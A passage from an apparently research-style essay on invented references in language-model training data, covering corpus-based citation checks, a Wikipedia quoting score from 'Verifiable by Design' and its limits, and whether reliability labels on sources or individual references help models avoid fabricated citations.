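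The list contains the documents in the corpus but not the works they cite, so it would exclude the Van der Geer article. However, it would include a news story that quotes an imaginary sleep researcher, and the model could cite that story correctly. A reader also may not be able to find an allowed title. Huang and colleagues had a language model write new titles for some web pages, and had GPT-4o write 7,593 web-style documents to support claims that lacked a source. Their corpus therefore contained invented sources that the program would accept.

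*DebugLM* (2026) uses one tag for each training dataset, because tagging every example separately would take too much computing power. The tags could help developers find the dataset behind a bad answer, but they would not identify a specific page for a reader to check.

### Quoting the training data

Zhang, Marone and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable by Design*, trained models to repeat the wording of Wikipedia, so that a program could check it. They had each model write several answers to a question and scored them by

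quoting score = 25-character sequences found in Wikipedia / all 25-character sequences in the answer.

They then trained the model to prefer the higher-scoring answers. The average score of Llama 2 7B Chat rose from 34.9% to 54.5% on questions like those in training, and from 26.8% to 41.4% on questions from a Reddit forum. The base version of Llama 2 7B was scored on its continuations of Wikipedia passages, and its score rose from 25.7% to 59.2%.

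The share of the chat model's TruthfulQA answers that were both truthful and informative also rose from 46.6% to 51.5%, although the model declined to answer a little more often. Its scores on four general tests fell by less than two points each.

The quoting score does not measure whether a quotation is accurate. The words "is one of the most famous" are exactly 25 characters long, so they would count even in a sentence about an invented person. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the score does not distinguish many short matches from a few long ones. The model doesn't put the copied words in quotation marks or say where they came from. Even a long, exact match can repeat a false attribution from Wikipedia.

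### Invented sources on trusted sites

Many invented references appear in places that a model would have good reason to trust. Zhao and colleagues estimated a much higher rate of invented references in SSRN than in PubMed Central, so a model that could tell the two apart might learn to rely less on SSRN. But PubMed Central had far more invented references in total, and a label that increased trust in it could make those references more influential.

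Credibility also varies within a source, since a newspaper can report the weather accurately and misquote a politician on the same page. The Learn2Discern benchmark, described in *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026), treats this as a central weakness of rating whole sources. Such ratings do influence models when they appear in prompts. *Multi-Channel Mitigation of Source-Trust Shortcuts in Fact-Checking RL Agents* (2026) swapped the "high" and "low" reliability labels on evidence without changing the evidence itself. In 49 of 50 comparisons, the models' confidence and their decisions to search further responded to the labels as the researchers intended. A wrong label could therefore mislead a model about good text.

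Labels on individual references would be more precise. Developers could mark each reference as found or not found in an index of published works. Keeping the ones they couldn't find, instead of deleting them, would preserve references to genuine but obscure papers.

*MAPLE* (2026) offers a design for testing this. The researchers trained models with 500 million parameters on 41.9 billion tokens of news, with or without labels for the web address, country and continent. They can measure the effect of labels in training separately from the effect of labels in the prompt. In the made-up scientific literature suggested earlier, researchers could label references as verified or unverified. They should also test prompts without labels, because most people who ask for a reference will not supply a label.
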